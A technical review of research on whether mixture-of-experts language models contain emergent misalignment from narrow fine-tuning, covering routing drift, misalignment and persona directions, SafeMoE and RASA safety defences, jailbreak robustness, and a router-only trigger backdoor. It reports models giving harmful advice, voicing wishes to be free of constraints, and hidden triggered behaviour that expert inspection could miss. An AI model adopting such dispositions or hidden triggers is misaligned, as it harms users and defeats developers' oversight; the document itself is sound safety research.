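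When Su and colleagues skipped these three experts, later tokens' attention to the first token fell by about 90% in most layers. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell from 70.2% to 55.0%, and accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. Skipping three random experts made almost no difference. In the model's reasoning mode, the score on a set of contest problems fell from 88.0 to 1.4, and the model tended to repeat itself until it reached its output length limit.

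The attention measurements are good evidence that an expert's output at one token can change what many later tokens attend to. The benchmark losses are harder to attribute to this effect, because Su and colleagues skipped the three experts wherever the router selected them, and some of the loss may come from other tokens that used them. The experts are also extreme cases, and removing them damages the model's general functioning rather than a disposition. Some newer models may depend less on this mechanism. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, and LongCat-Flash, which adds a training penalty against such large values.

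### The generated text as a carrier

An expert can also influence later tokens by changing what the model writes, since each generated token becomes part of the input for the next. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) changed the output of Qwen3-30B-A3B without changing any weights. They raised the router's scores for the experts that typically process colons in clock times, so that tokens passed through those experts. The prompts ended with a colon from a Python type annotation, after which the model would normally write a type. With the forced experts, digits made up 79% of the continuation, compared with 9% for normal routing and 2% for randomly chosen experts.

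Athmaram and colleagues then forced the experts for only the first four of 12 generated tokens, and 60% of the text was still digits. If the effect had ended with the forcing, the figure would have been roughly a third. They suggest that the format reinforces itself because digits make more digits likely. Later tokens could also attend to the altered keys and values of the first four. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, but feeding the same generated text back into the model with normal routing throughout would.

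Topics didn't persist the same way. Forcing experts associated with religion made English religion words about seven times as likely as forcing random experts, even though the researchers had identified those experts from Chinese words. But the probability was below 1%. In a similar test with money, the generated text contained no more money words than with random experts. The model's scores can therefore change in a real and consistent way without the change showing up in its text. Harmful advice may behave more like a format, since an answer that begins by recommending a crime tends to continue that way. Athmaram and colleagues didn't test dispositions, however.

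They also varied how much weight the forced experts received. At a weight of 0.42, typical of a token's top expert, the religion experts raised the probability of religion words to 3.45 times its normal level. At a weight of one eighth, an equal share among eight experts, they had no measurable effect. This fits the formula for $\delta_s$, in which the routing weight scales everything the expert contributes. A changed expert may therefore have little effect at tokens where the router gives it a small weight.

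### When the output stays exactly the same

Zheng and colleagues' result for languages generalizes to any text. Fine-tuning can change any set of experts, in any layers, provided the router and the shared weights (including any shared experts) stay frozen. If the original model selects none of the changed experts at any position in the text, in any layer, the fine-tuned model gives exactly the same next-token probabilities as the original at every position.

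The layer-by-layer argument for languages also applies here, by induction. Every position enters the layer with the same vector as before, and the attention weights are unchanged, so attention carries no difference from one position to another. The router and the selected experts therefore also give the same results as before, and every position enters the next layer with its vector unchanged.

The proof's condition depends only on which experts the original model selects, so a developer can check whether a text meets it by logging the original model's routing, without running the fine-tuned model.

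The condition must hold for the whole context, including earlier turns. Suppose fine-tuning on bad medical advice has changed one expert. A user asks a medical question, some of whose tokens use that expert, and then asks for a recipe in the same conversation. The recipe answer may change even if none of its tokens use the expert, because they can attend to the medical tokens. In a new conversation containing only the recipe question, the answer would be the same as before fine-tuning if no token selected the expert.

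During text generation, the original and fine-tuned models assign the same next-token probabilities until the router sends a generated token to a changed expert. After that, the probabilities may differ, though possibly only slightly.

### How often a text avoids the changed experts

Suppose that outside the training domain, the router sends one token in 1,000 to the changed expert. If tokens are independent, the probability that a 500-token text avoids it is

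$$(1-0.001)^{500} \approx 0.61$$

With ten such experts, the probability is $0.61^{10}$, or about 0.7%. Even rare selection therefore uses up the guarantee quickly:

| Off-domain tokens that select each changed expert | 500-token texts that avoid one expert | 500-token texts that avoid all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 61% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 95% |

One token in 1,000 is a low rate. A model that selects 8 of 128 experts for each token sends the average expert one token in 16, about 60 times that rate. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) calculates that with uniform routing, 16 tokens would use 82 of the 128 experts in a layer. By the same formula, 100 tokens would use nearly all of them. Even with 8 of 256 experts, as in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 100 tokens would use about 96%.

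Real routing is uneven, which slows this growth but doesn't stop it. *SlimWise* (2026) found that the number of experts a model uses still approached the total when it processed several requests at once. *XShare* (2026) reports that 32 tokens used 62% of all experts and 64 tokens used 95%. Those tokens come from different requests, however, and the tokens of one text are more alike. *MoE-Beyond* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V2-Lite kept reusing a small set of experts within a single prompt, while its usage over many prompts was nearly uniform.

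Such clustering increases the share of texts that never use an expert that is rare on average. Suppose nine texts in ten never use the changed expert and the tenth uses it for one token in 100. The average rate is still one in 1,000, but about 90% of 500-token texts now never use the expert, instead of 61%. With ten changed experts, about 90% of texts use none of them if the same tenth of texts uses all ten, and about 35% use none if an independently chosen tenth uses each expert.

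Regular patterns can have the opposite effect. If exactly one token in every 500-token text selects the changed expert, no text avoids it, whereas independent selection at the same average rate would let 37% of texts avoid it. Such a pattern is most likely at the start of a text. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's vector depends only on that token. It therefore selects the same experts in every text it begins, as does every token in a fixed system prompt. Su and colleagues confirm that the first token strongly selects the super experts whatever the dataset. If fine-tuning changed one of those experts, nearly every text would use it.

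In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang and colleagues found that question words and words such as "the", "a" and "in" kept selecting the same few experts across subjects. Specialist terms were spread over many experts, and their routing depended more on context. *What Gets Activated* (2026) adds that tokens at the start of a sentence are more likely to select "driver" experts, which it identifies by their causal effect on the output. Almost any English text contains common words and sentence openings, so whether a text reaches a changed expert could depend more on whether that expert handles ordinary words than on the text's subject.

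These probabilities are for an exact guarantee and don't measure how much harm follows once a text loses it. If a single "the" selects the changed expert with a small routing weight, the model's answer will probably be the same. The expert can produce a broad disposition only if its output reaches something the rest of the model already responds to.

### Misalignment as a direction in the residual stream

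There is good evidence that dense models have a direction in the residual stream that can cause misaligned behavior. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice until 18.8% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then averaged the residual stream over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and took the difference at each layer as a misalignment direction. Adding this direction to the original model at a single layer, without changing any weights, produced misaligned answers for layers 12 to 31 of the 48, at rates of up to 50% in the middle layers.

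Conversely, in a model with nine rank-1 adapters trained on the same medical data, removing each layer's own direction lowered misalignment from 11.25% to zero, and removing a single direction at all layers lowered it to 1%. Removing the same direction from a model with far more adapters, trained on extreme-sports advice, lowered misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%. Models with different training data and different trainable weights therefore seem to rely on much the same direction. This direction probably also links the attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir found in three fine-tuned models.

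An expert may not need to write the misalignment direction itself. In a dense model with one rank-1 adapter in layer 24, the vector the adapter added was almost perpendicular to that layer's misalignment direction, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04. But the changes the two vectors caused in later layers had a similarity of 0.42, far more than random vectors would produce. The later layers had their original weights, so unchanged parts of the model must have made the effects more similar. In the same way, a changed expert's output might become a broad disposition only after other experts and attention have processed it. The comparison is imperfect because the dense adapter acted on every token.

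*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* presents evidence that the relevant directions exist before any harmful training. In its experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed identical answers twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were the same, the difference in the residual stream reflected the model's representation of the speaker. The main directions of this difference overlapped strongly across four domains, including code. Adding them to the original model at increasing strength raised misalignment from zero to 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

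The same study found that training on three different kinds of bad advice shifted the models' streams in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 on an index that gave 0.11 for matched random adapters. But removing the persona directions from an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers reduced misalignment by only 36%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%. The other experiments, which removed misalignment almost completely, used a direction derived from misaligned answers, and that direction may also include parts of misalignment unrelated to persona. Both sets of results use the same base model, and the persona study has a single author.

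A vector's effect also depends on the layer where it enters the stream. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding a vector to the stream in Qwen3.5-27B produced misalignment, though too strong a vector made the text degenerate. Adding the vector at layers 24 and 25 produced almost no misalignment. A changed expert in a late layer might therefore have less broad influence than one in an early or middle layer, although the layer where the effect disappears differs between models.

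### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to describe each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, each with its own direction. They trained one with 2.1 million features on the middle layer's activations for pretraining text. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice or insecure code, they picked the 1,000 features whose activity on the test prompts had increased most and tested each by adding its direction to the stream.

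Ten features had the clearest effect. Adding any of them to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was active mainly on quotes from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Several others were related to sarcasm. The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their study.

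Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while adding a satire feature increased factual errors. Misalignment in GPT-4o is thus probably a mixture of several directions, and the mixture depends on the training data.

Wang and colleagues suggest why narrow training can have broad effects. A model learns many personas during pretraining, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice strengthens a persona that would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more likely. The persona's other behaviours then appear on unrelated questions. Consistent with this account, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although measured misalignment was still zero.

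If this explanation is right, it weakens the case for expert isolation. A changed expert would only have to push the residual stream towards a persona that the rest of the model already represents, rather than store all of a misaligned model's behavior itself. If the push were strong enough, unchanged experts could then produce harmful answers on other subjects.

The steering experiments don't show that steering at a few tokens is enough to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues added the feature's direction at every token, whereas a changed expert acts only where the router selects it. The key and value swaps by Loos and Eberle are closer to what attention would have to do, but they also used the fine-tuned model's keys and values for all the tokens. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would add the misalignment direction at one token in 1,000, then one in 100, and measure misalignment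 in the answers.

Researchers can also find directions in the stream that the model doesn't use. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors in medical answers and found directions that let a classifier tell different kinds of failure apart. Adding those directions didn't reliably change the answers, and adding a component the failures shared lowered performance by 12 points. So showing that a changed expert's output is visible at other tokens doesn't establish that the model uses it there. The misalignment and persona directions are better supported because adding and removing them changed what the models wrote.

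### Refusal in mixture-of-experts models

Those misalignment experiments are of limited use for locating a disposition among experts, because the Qwen2.5 models are dense and GPT-4o's architecture is not public. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) provides a more direct result for refusal in three mixture-of-experts models, gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. It reports that directions from expert outputs recovered, on average, 54% to 78% of the effect of a refusal direction from the full residual stream. At a fixed location in the model, the figure fell to 46% when the system prompt contained safety instructions.

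Expert outputs therefore carry much of the refusal signal in these models, but apparently not all of it. The full residual stream also contains what attention and all earlier layers have added, so the rest could come from attention, which Marbut and colleagues didn't measure separately, or from experts in earlier layers.

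## How changes in the shared stream alter which experts are chosen

The guarantee for texts that use none of the changed experts holds only while the shared weights stay frozen. Changing attention, like changing an earlier expert, alters the router's input, which can cause routing drift even when the router is frozen.

### When one expert replaces another

The router's score for expert $i$ is $z_i = w_i\cdot\bar{u}$, where $w_i$ is the expert's row in the router matrix and $\bar{u}$ is the normalised stream at the token. With a prime for values after fine-tuning, the score changes by

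$$z'_i - z_i = (w'_i - w_i)\cdot\bar{u} + w'_i\cdot(\bar{u}' - \bar{u})$$

*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) splits the change in an expert's score the same way, into one term from changes to the router's weights and another from changes to the stream. Freezing the router removes only the first term. In gpt-oss-20b, each score also includes a constant for that expert, according to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), but if that constant is frozen, it doesn't contribute to the change.

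Suppose the router is frozen and the stream changes by $\Delta = \bar{u}'-\bar{u}$. A rejected expert $j$ then overtakes a selected expert $i$ exactly when

$$(w_j - w_i)\cdot\Delta > z_i - z_j$$

The set of selected experts changes if at least one rejected expert's score overtakes that of a selected expert. The routing margin is the gap between the scores of the last selected expert and the first rejected one, which is the smallest gap between any selected and rejected expert. If every score moves by less than half this margin, the selection stays the same. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) makes the related point that the same error in the router's input can be harmless for a token with a large margin but change the selection for a token with a small one.

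For example, let a router that selects four experts give its top five the scores 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. The margin is 0.1. An update to attention lowers the fourth score by 0.05 and raises the fifth by 0.07, so the difference between them changes by 0.12, which is enough for a swap:

| Expert | Score before | Score after | Routing weight before | Routing weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 1.00 | 0.95 | 21% | 0 |
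| Fifth | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0 | 21% |

If the fifth score had started at 0.8, the same update would have left the selection unchanged and lowered the fourth expert's weight by less than one percentage point. A small change in the stream can therefore have almost no effect on the mixture of experts or replace a fifth of it, depending on the gap between the fourth and fifth scores.

Only part of $\Delta$ affects a given router. *RARE* (2026), a method for steering mixture-of-experts models, removes the part of a steering vector that affects the router, so that the vector changes the representation without changing the routing. In gpt-oss-20b, the differences between the 32 rows of a router span at most 31 of the stream's 2,880 dimensions. A change in a random direction would have only about a tenth of its length in those dimensions. But fine-tuning does not make random changes, and dimensions that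 do not affect one router may affect the next. The 24 routers together could depend on up to 744 dimensions. The part of $\Delta$ that does not affect a router still changes the outputs of its experts, which then reach the routers of later layers.

Athmaram and colleagues forced a model to use particular experts and found that a different selection can change what the model writes even if no weight changes. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the more random noise was added to the routing, the further the model's original top choice for the next token fell in the ranking.

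### What a flat router would mean for gpt-oss-20b

The selected experts' share of the probability roughly indicates how small the margins are. This share comes from a softmax over the scores of all experts, including the rejected ones. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) notes that the top $K$ of $n$ experts must hold at least $K/n$ of the total. For gpt-oss-20b, that minimum is 4/32, or 12.5%, reached only when all the router's scores are equal.

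An upper limit on the margin follows from a step in a proof in *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). Let $G$ be the selected experts' share and $m$ the margin. Every rejected expert scores at most as high as the first rejected one, and every selected expert scores at least as high as the last selected one, so

$$\frac{1-G}{G} \le \frac{n-K}{K}\,e^{-m}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad m \le \ln\left(\frac{n-K}{K}\cdot\frac{G}{1-G}\right)$$

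Suppose, for illustration, that the four selected experts in gpt-oss-20b held 15% of the probability. The model's weights are public, so anyone can measure the real value. The margin could then be at most 0.21. The 28 rejected experts would average about 3% each (85%/28), and the last selected expert must have at least that probability. Its routing weight would therefore be at least 20%, since 3% is a fifth of 15%. With probabilities spread this evenly, swaps would be easy to cause, and each would replace a substantial part of the expert layer's output.

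OLMoE's router is more selective. *MoE-Spec* (2026) reports that eight experts capture more than 90% of its routing probability on code. That figure pools 63 tokens at a time, so each token's own top eight must hold at least as much on average. The margin between the eighth and ninth experts may still be small, since the first few experts may hold nearly all the probability. Those two could then swap easily, but the swap would make little difference because the eighth expert's weight would be tiny.

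### Routing drift after fine-tuning attention

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how fine-tuning changes the routing of harmful requests. They compared the original model's routing probabilities $p_i$ with the fine-tuned model's $p'_i$ at the last token of each request:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

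This measure, the KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. It can grow even when the same experts are chosen, because the probabilities can change while those experts still rank highest.

In OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, routing drift increased throughout training, and so did harmful answers. This happened when 500 of the 5,500 training examples were harmful, and to a lesser extent when the models trained only on ordinary instructions. Kim and colleagues report a strong correlation between drift and harmful answers. But both rise with the number of training steps, so they could be correlated even if neither caused the other.

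The result is especially relevant to shared weights because the main experiments used LoRA adapters only on attention matrices, and in OLMoE only on the query and value matrices. The experts and routers stayed frozen, so all the drift came from changes in the stream. The drift was largest in OLMoE's upper layers.

To counter the drift, Kim and colleagues developed SafeMoE, which adds a second kind of training step to fine-tuning. SafeMoE first runs the original model on 100 harmful requests and records its routing probabilities at the last token of each. Then, usually once per pass through the fine-tuning data, it trains the model to reproduce those probabilities. The extra steps don't include any examples of refusals.

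They tested SafeMoE on eight models. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that an automatic judge classified as unsafe:

| Model | Harmful training examples | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 500 of 5,500 | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 500 of 5,500 | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 500 of 5,500 | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 500 of 500 | 2 | 84 | 7 |
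| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 500 of 500 | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 500 of 500 | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 500 of 500 | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 500 of 500 | 7 | 78 | 8 |

The first three models were learning to summarise dialogues, and SafeMoE lowered their scores on that task by at most one point. The defence also worked when they learned to write database queries instead, though OLMoE still gave unsafe answers 17% of the time. SafeMoE increased OLMoE's training time by about 2%. Applying it only to the upper half of OLMoE's layers worked about as well as applying it to all of them. SafeMoE also worked when Kim and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's weights, reducing unsafe answers from 58% to 2%.

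Kim and colleagues conclude that routing has a central role in safety. SafeMoE is clearly effective, but it may work for another reason. With frozen routers, it can restore the old routing probabilities only by training attention to restore part of the stream. Matching 64 probabilities for a token in one OLMoE layer constrains up to 63 directions of that token's vector. Those directions may also carry information about the request that later layers need in order to refuse, whichever experts they use. A more direct test would force the fine-tuned model to use the original model's experts, without further training, and check whether it refuses again.

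### Safety scores that depend on altered routing

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, from February 2026, describes a similar test in models trained to be safer. The researchers fine-tuned OLMoE to resist jailbreaks, either by training all its parameters or with their own method, RASA. They then recorded which routes the original model used for each jailbreak prompt and forced the fine-tuned models to use them while reading the prompt. During the answer, routing was free again. The table shows the percentage of harmless responses:

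| Type of jailbreak | Original model | All parameters trained | Same, with original routing | RASA | Same, with original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Nested story | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Restoring the original routing removed between half and three quarters of the improvement from full-parameter training. Mixtral 8x7B showed a similar drop of about 40 points. The researchers call this an alignment shortcut: training lowers the safety loss partly by routing prompts to other experts, without correcting the experts responsible for unsafe answers. A new jailbreak could reach those experts again.

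The size of the drop probably overstates how much the model relied on avoiding unsafe experts. In the fully trained model, jailbreak prompts activated the experts that the study calls safety-critical only 15–18% less often than in the original. Forcing the old routes also combines inputs and experts in ways that did not occur in training, which could weaken refusal by itself. The test is much easier for RASA because its routing stays close to the original, with a KL divergence five to nine times smaller. Still, the experiment provides causal evidence that the fully trained model's safety depends on its new routing.

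RASA separates expert training from router training so that the router cannot lower the loss on its own. It uses pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one in a plain form that the model refuses and one as a jailbreak that succeeds. In the expert phase, it picks the 10–15% of experts in each layer whose activation frequency increases most from the plain prompt to the jailbreak, then trains them to refuse while the router is frozen.

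The router phase freezes the experts and trains the router to give jailbreak prompts the same average routing probabilities as their plain versions. RASA includes this phase partly because the expert updates change the input to later routers, and this can send harmless requests to experts that have just learned to refuse. RASA alternates the two phases for three rounds.

The ablations leave out or change parts of the method. The table gives the difference from full RASA in percentage points for OLMoE, first for the altered-text jailbreak and then for the nested story:

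| Variant | Harmless responses to the jailbreak used in training | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No router phase | 0 / −10 | +12 / +2 |
| No expert phase | −82 / −92 | +5 / −2 |
| Experts and router trained together | −6 / −8 | +11 / +8 |
| Randomly chosen experts | 0 / 0 | +22 / +72 |
| All parameters trained | −1 / 0 | +60 / +88 |

The expert phase is clearly essential, but the evidence for the router phase is weaker. According to the paper, leaving out the router phase makes the model less robust to other jailbreaks, but the OLMoE scores on those jailbreaks changed by at most 8 points and sometimes improved.

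Training randomly chosen experts made the model resist the trained jailbreaks as well as training the selected ones did, but it caused many more unnecessary refusals. The researchers suggest that with random experts, this resistance comes mainly from disturbed routing, but they don't report a routing restoration test for that variant. Another possibility is that many experts can learn to refuse, as the ESFT results on ordinary tasks would suggest.

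This also limits the RASA paper's restoration and transplant tests of expert weights, neither of which establishes that the selected experts caused the original weakness. Returning the selected experts to their original weights lowered harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while returning the same number of random experts lowered them only to 92%. But RASA had mainly trained the selected experts, so restoring most of the random ones changed little or nothing. Copying the repaired experts into the original model raised harmless responses from 10% to 74%, which is good evidence that most of the new refusal behaviour was in those experts.

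SafeMoE did little against these jailbreaks in the RASA experiments. OLMoE's share of harmless responses rose only from 47% to 53% for altered text and from 10% to 18% for the nested story. This makes sense because SafeMoE preserves the original model's routing, and the jailbreaks already worked on that model. Preserving the routing can protect existing refusals from later fine-tuning, but it cannot correct responses that were already unsafe in the original model.

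### Behaviour stored in the router

Training can also produce a new behaviour when the router is the only part that changes. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports that training OLMoE's router with all experts frozen made the model produce a target behaviour on inputs containing a trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same. The behaviour therefore depended on new routes to existing experts.

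Blocking the expert most associated with the trigger in each layer reduced the behaviour from about 99.8% of triggered inputs to about 23%, averaged over eight training runs. Blocking comparable experts had little effect. Most of the reduction came from blocking a single expert in layer 2. The model already tended to send triggered inputs to that expert before the router was trained, but this had no such influence on the output then.

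In RASA, training only the router produced almost no protection against jailbreaks, but this does not necessarily conflict with the workshop result. RASA's router phase matches routing probabilities and never trains the model to produce a refusal, whereas the workshop experiment trained the router towards a particular behaviour. That behaviour was a response to a trigger, which is much narrower than a disposition such as giving harmful advice on many subjects. Still, a developer who inspects only the experts after fine-tuning could miss a behaviour like this one, because the experts' weights would not have changed.

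### Do routers sort by topic or by disposition?

SafeMoE and RASA both assume that certain experts are especially important for safety and that routing determines whether a harmful request reaches them. *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that routers choose experts mostly by the topic of a request. On this view, harmful and harmless questions about a subject go to the same experts, and the decision to refuse happens inside those experts. That would fit Marbut and colleagues' finding that expert outputs carry much of the refusal signal.

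Their first probe compared a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request. They fed both texts through the model and identified the eight experts with the most routing weight in each layer. As a control, they compared refusals of different requests:

| Model | Shared experts out of 8, refusal and compliance | Shared experts out of 8, refusals of different requests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 |
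| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 |

A refusal and a compliant answer to the same request shared more experts than two refusals of different requests did. This is surprising because refusals tend to be worded alike, and other studies have found that common words keep selecting the same experts. If the result holds up, the request strongly influences the routing of the answer. The difference is small for Qwen3, however, at about half an expert per layer.

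The second probe took harmless coding and translation requests and added a prefix that made the model answer in the style of a refusal. Coding requests with and without the prefix shared 7.04 of their top eight experts, and translation requests shared 7.68. Coding and translation requests that both had the prefix shared only 2.93. This comparison can't separate the effect of topic from that of wording and format, because adding a prefix leaves the words of the request unchanged, while switching from coding to translation changes nearly all of them.

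The third probe is better suited to isolating intent. Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure and subject, for example turning a request to hack a government database into one to protect it. The difference in routing, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence), was 0.10 for the matched pairs, compared with 0.24 for random pairs of harmful requests and 0.23 for random pairs of harmless ones. Changing the intent therefore had less than half the effect of changing the whole request. That is still considerable, though some of it may come from the words that the rewriting changed, and the paper lists only seven pairs.

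Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025) report in *Mixture of Tunable Experts* that DeepSeek-R1 selects a few of its 14,848 routed experts more often on prompts that it refuses, and that its refusals partly depend on them. Many of the refused prompts were about events in China, so those experts may be responding to the topic. In the RASA study, the three types of jailbreak increased the use of overlapping sets of experts (a Jaccard overlap of 0.31 to 0.38, compared with about 0.07 by chance). The jailbreak prompts made the same kinds of harmful request in different wording, so topic could again explain part of the overlap.

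The two sets of results can both hold. Routing can mostly follow topic even if a few experts have a large effect on safety, and an average over all layers can hide those experts. If a refusal and a compliant answer share 7.92 of eight experts in each of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers, they differ in about two experts across the whole model. The same calculation gives about four for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 39 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Dahlke and colleagues needed only ten experts to change many of DeepSeek-R1's refusals.

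Averaging over tokens could also hide differences in routing. Zhang and colleagues average over whole answers or prompts, while Kim and colleagues look only at the last token of the request, just before the model starts to answer. If routing differs mainly at that token, averaging over 50 tokens would shrink the difference to about a fiftieth of its size.

If topic does determine most routing, an expert that learned to give bad medical advice would receive medical questions whatever the user's intent, including questions from patients asking for help. The router might send it fewer questions about cooking or history, but only to the extent that those subjects differ from medicine in the features the router uses.

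## Whether sparse models spread narrow fine-tuning less than dense ones

If experts confined a fine-tuned disposition to the domain of its training data, emergent misalignment should be weaker in mixture-of-experts models than in dense models with the same training. Experimental results so far are mixed. Small sparse models have mostly stayed aligned after training on insecure code, but the open models that this training misaligns most reliably are also sparse.

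### Small sparse models that stayed aligned

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, describes fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. The sparser models showed less misalignment, and the paper suggests that sparsity could help contain it. The researchers also fine-tuned specific experts on misaligned data, which is a more direct way to study containment than comparing whole models.

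Three models are too few to establish a trend. The router selects a quarter of the experts in Mixtral, an eighth in gpt-oss-20b and a sixteenth in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Even if sparsity had no effect, three models would fall in the predicted order one time in six, and a correlation across three points has to be stronger than −0.997 to be significant at the 5% level. Active parameters per token follow the same order, so they could explain the result equally well. But the shared weights make up a much smaller fraction of the active weights in Mixtral than in the other two models. If misalignment spread mainly through the shared weights, it should have spread least in Mixtral.

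In January 2026, two researchers at a hackathon ran a similar test on Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active. It combines experts and attention with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a compressed running state instead of looking back at each earlier token. The researchers trained the model on 6,000 examples of either insecure or secure code, using rank-32 LoRA in one run on each dataset and training all weights in another. They collected 1,200 answers from the original model and from each of 34 checkpoints saved during training, for a total of 42,000.

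No checkpoint gave more than 0.6% misaligned answers, and the rates were similar after fine-tuning on secure code. One possible trace of an effect is that 9 of 10,800 answers from the fully fine-tuned insecure-code model expressed a wish to be free from constraints, while the original and secure-code models gave no such answers. The researchers also suggest that the LoRA model may have been most vulnerable in the middle of training, because its misaligned answers peaked at seven and then fell to one. But the eight checkpoints of that run averaged 3.5 misaligned answers each, and at that average, chance alone would produce seven or more at some checkpoint in about 40% of runs.

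This test had only one run per condition. GPT-4.1-mini judged nine of the checkpoints, and the researchers used keyword searches and manual inspection for the other 26. They don't report how often the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, so it is unclear how well it learned the narrow task. They also didn't train a matched dense model, which leaves open whether one would have become misaligned under the same training.

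### Dense models and their sparse relatives

Yan, Xu and He (2025), in *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, compared dense and sparse models but studied a different effect. They fine-tuned models on harmless mathematics problems and measured how often the models then complied with 300 harmful requests. Before any fine-tuning, the sparse model in each of three pairs complied less often. In one pair, Mixtral answered 35% of the requests harmfully, compared with 76% for Mistral-7B. They note that this comparison was not controlled, because the released models differ in more than architecture.

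A later version of the paper, *When Thinking Backfires*, has four pairs and a useful control. The control dataset keeps the mathematics problems but asks questions that a model can answer by copying words from the text. Subtracting its effect leaves the part that comes from training on mathematical reasoning. The table gives the change in harmful answers in percentage points:

| Dense and sparse model | Dense, mathematics | Sparse, mathematics | Dense, mathematics minus control | Sparse, mathematics minus control |
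|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B and OLMoE | 0.3 | −0.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.7 | −0.1 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3.5-MoE | 5.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 11.3 | 16.6 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Without the control, Mixtral does worse than its dense relative. With the control, the sparse model changes less in all four pairs, which gives some support to containment. But in three of the pairs the gap is only about one point, or three requests out of 300. Only the Qwen pair shows a large difference, and those two models also differ greatly in total size.

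Yan and colleagues suggest that sparse models keep reasoning and safety in separate neurons. They took 300 mathematics problems and 300 harmful requests and found the 100 feed-forward neurons per layer that each set activated most often. In the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B, 83.3% of the layers had no neuron on both lists, while every layer of the dense Qwen3-4B had at least one.

Much of this contrast could come from the number of neurons available. A layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 98,304 feed-forward neurons across its experts, while a layer of Qwen3-4B has 9,728. Two random sets of 100 out of $N$ neurons have nothing in common with probability

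$$\left(1-\frac{100}{N}\right)^{100}$$

which is about 90% for the sparse model and 36% for the dense one. If the count treats each expert's neurons as separate, the sparse model therefore has slightly more overlap than chance would give, not less. Selecting the same fraction of neurons in both models would be a fairer comparison. Zhou and colleagues, who selected a fixed fraction of neurons in six mixture-of-experts models, found more overlap between domains than chance would give.

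The overlap was also measured before fine-tuning and leaves out attention. It may give some idea of which neurons a mathematics dataset would change, but it doesn't measure how far the change spreads.

### Misalignment in the largest sparse models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and separately on secure code as a control. They trained the open models with rank-32 LoRA adapters on all attention and feed-forward projections, using one pass over 5,400 examples and two random seeds. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

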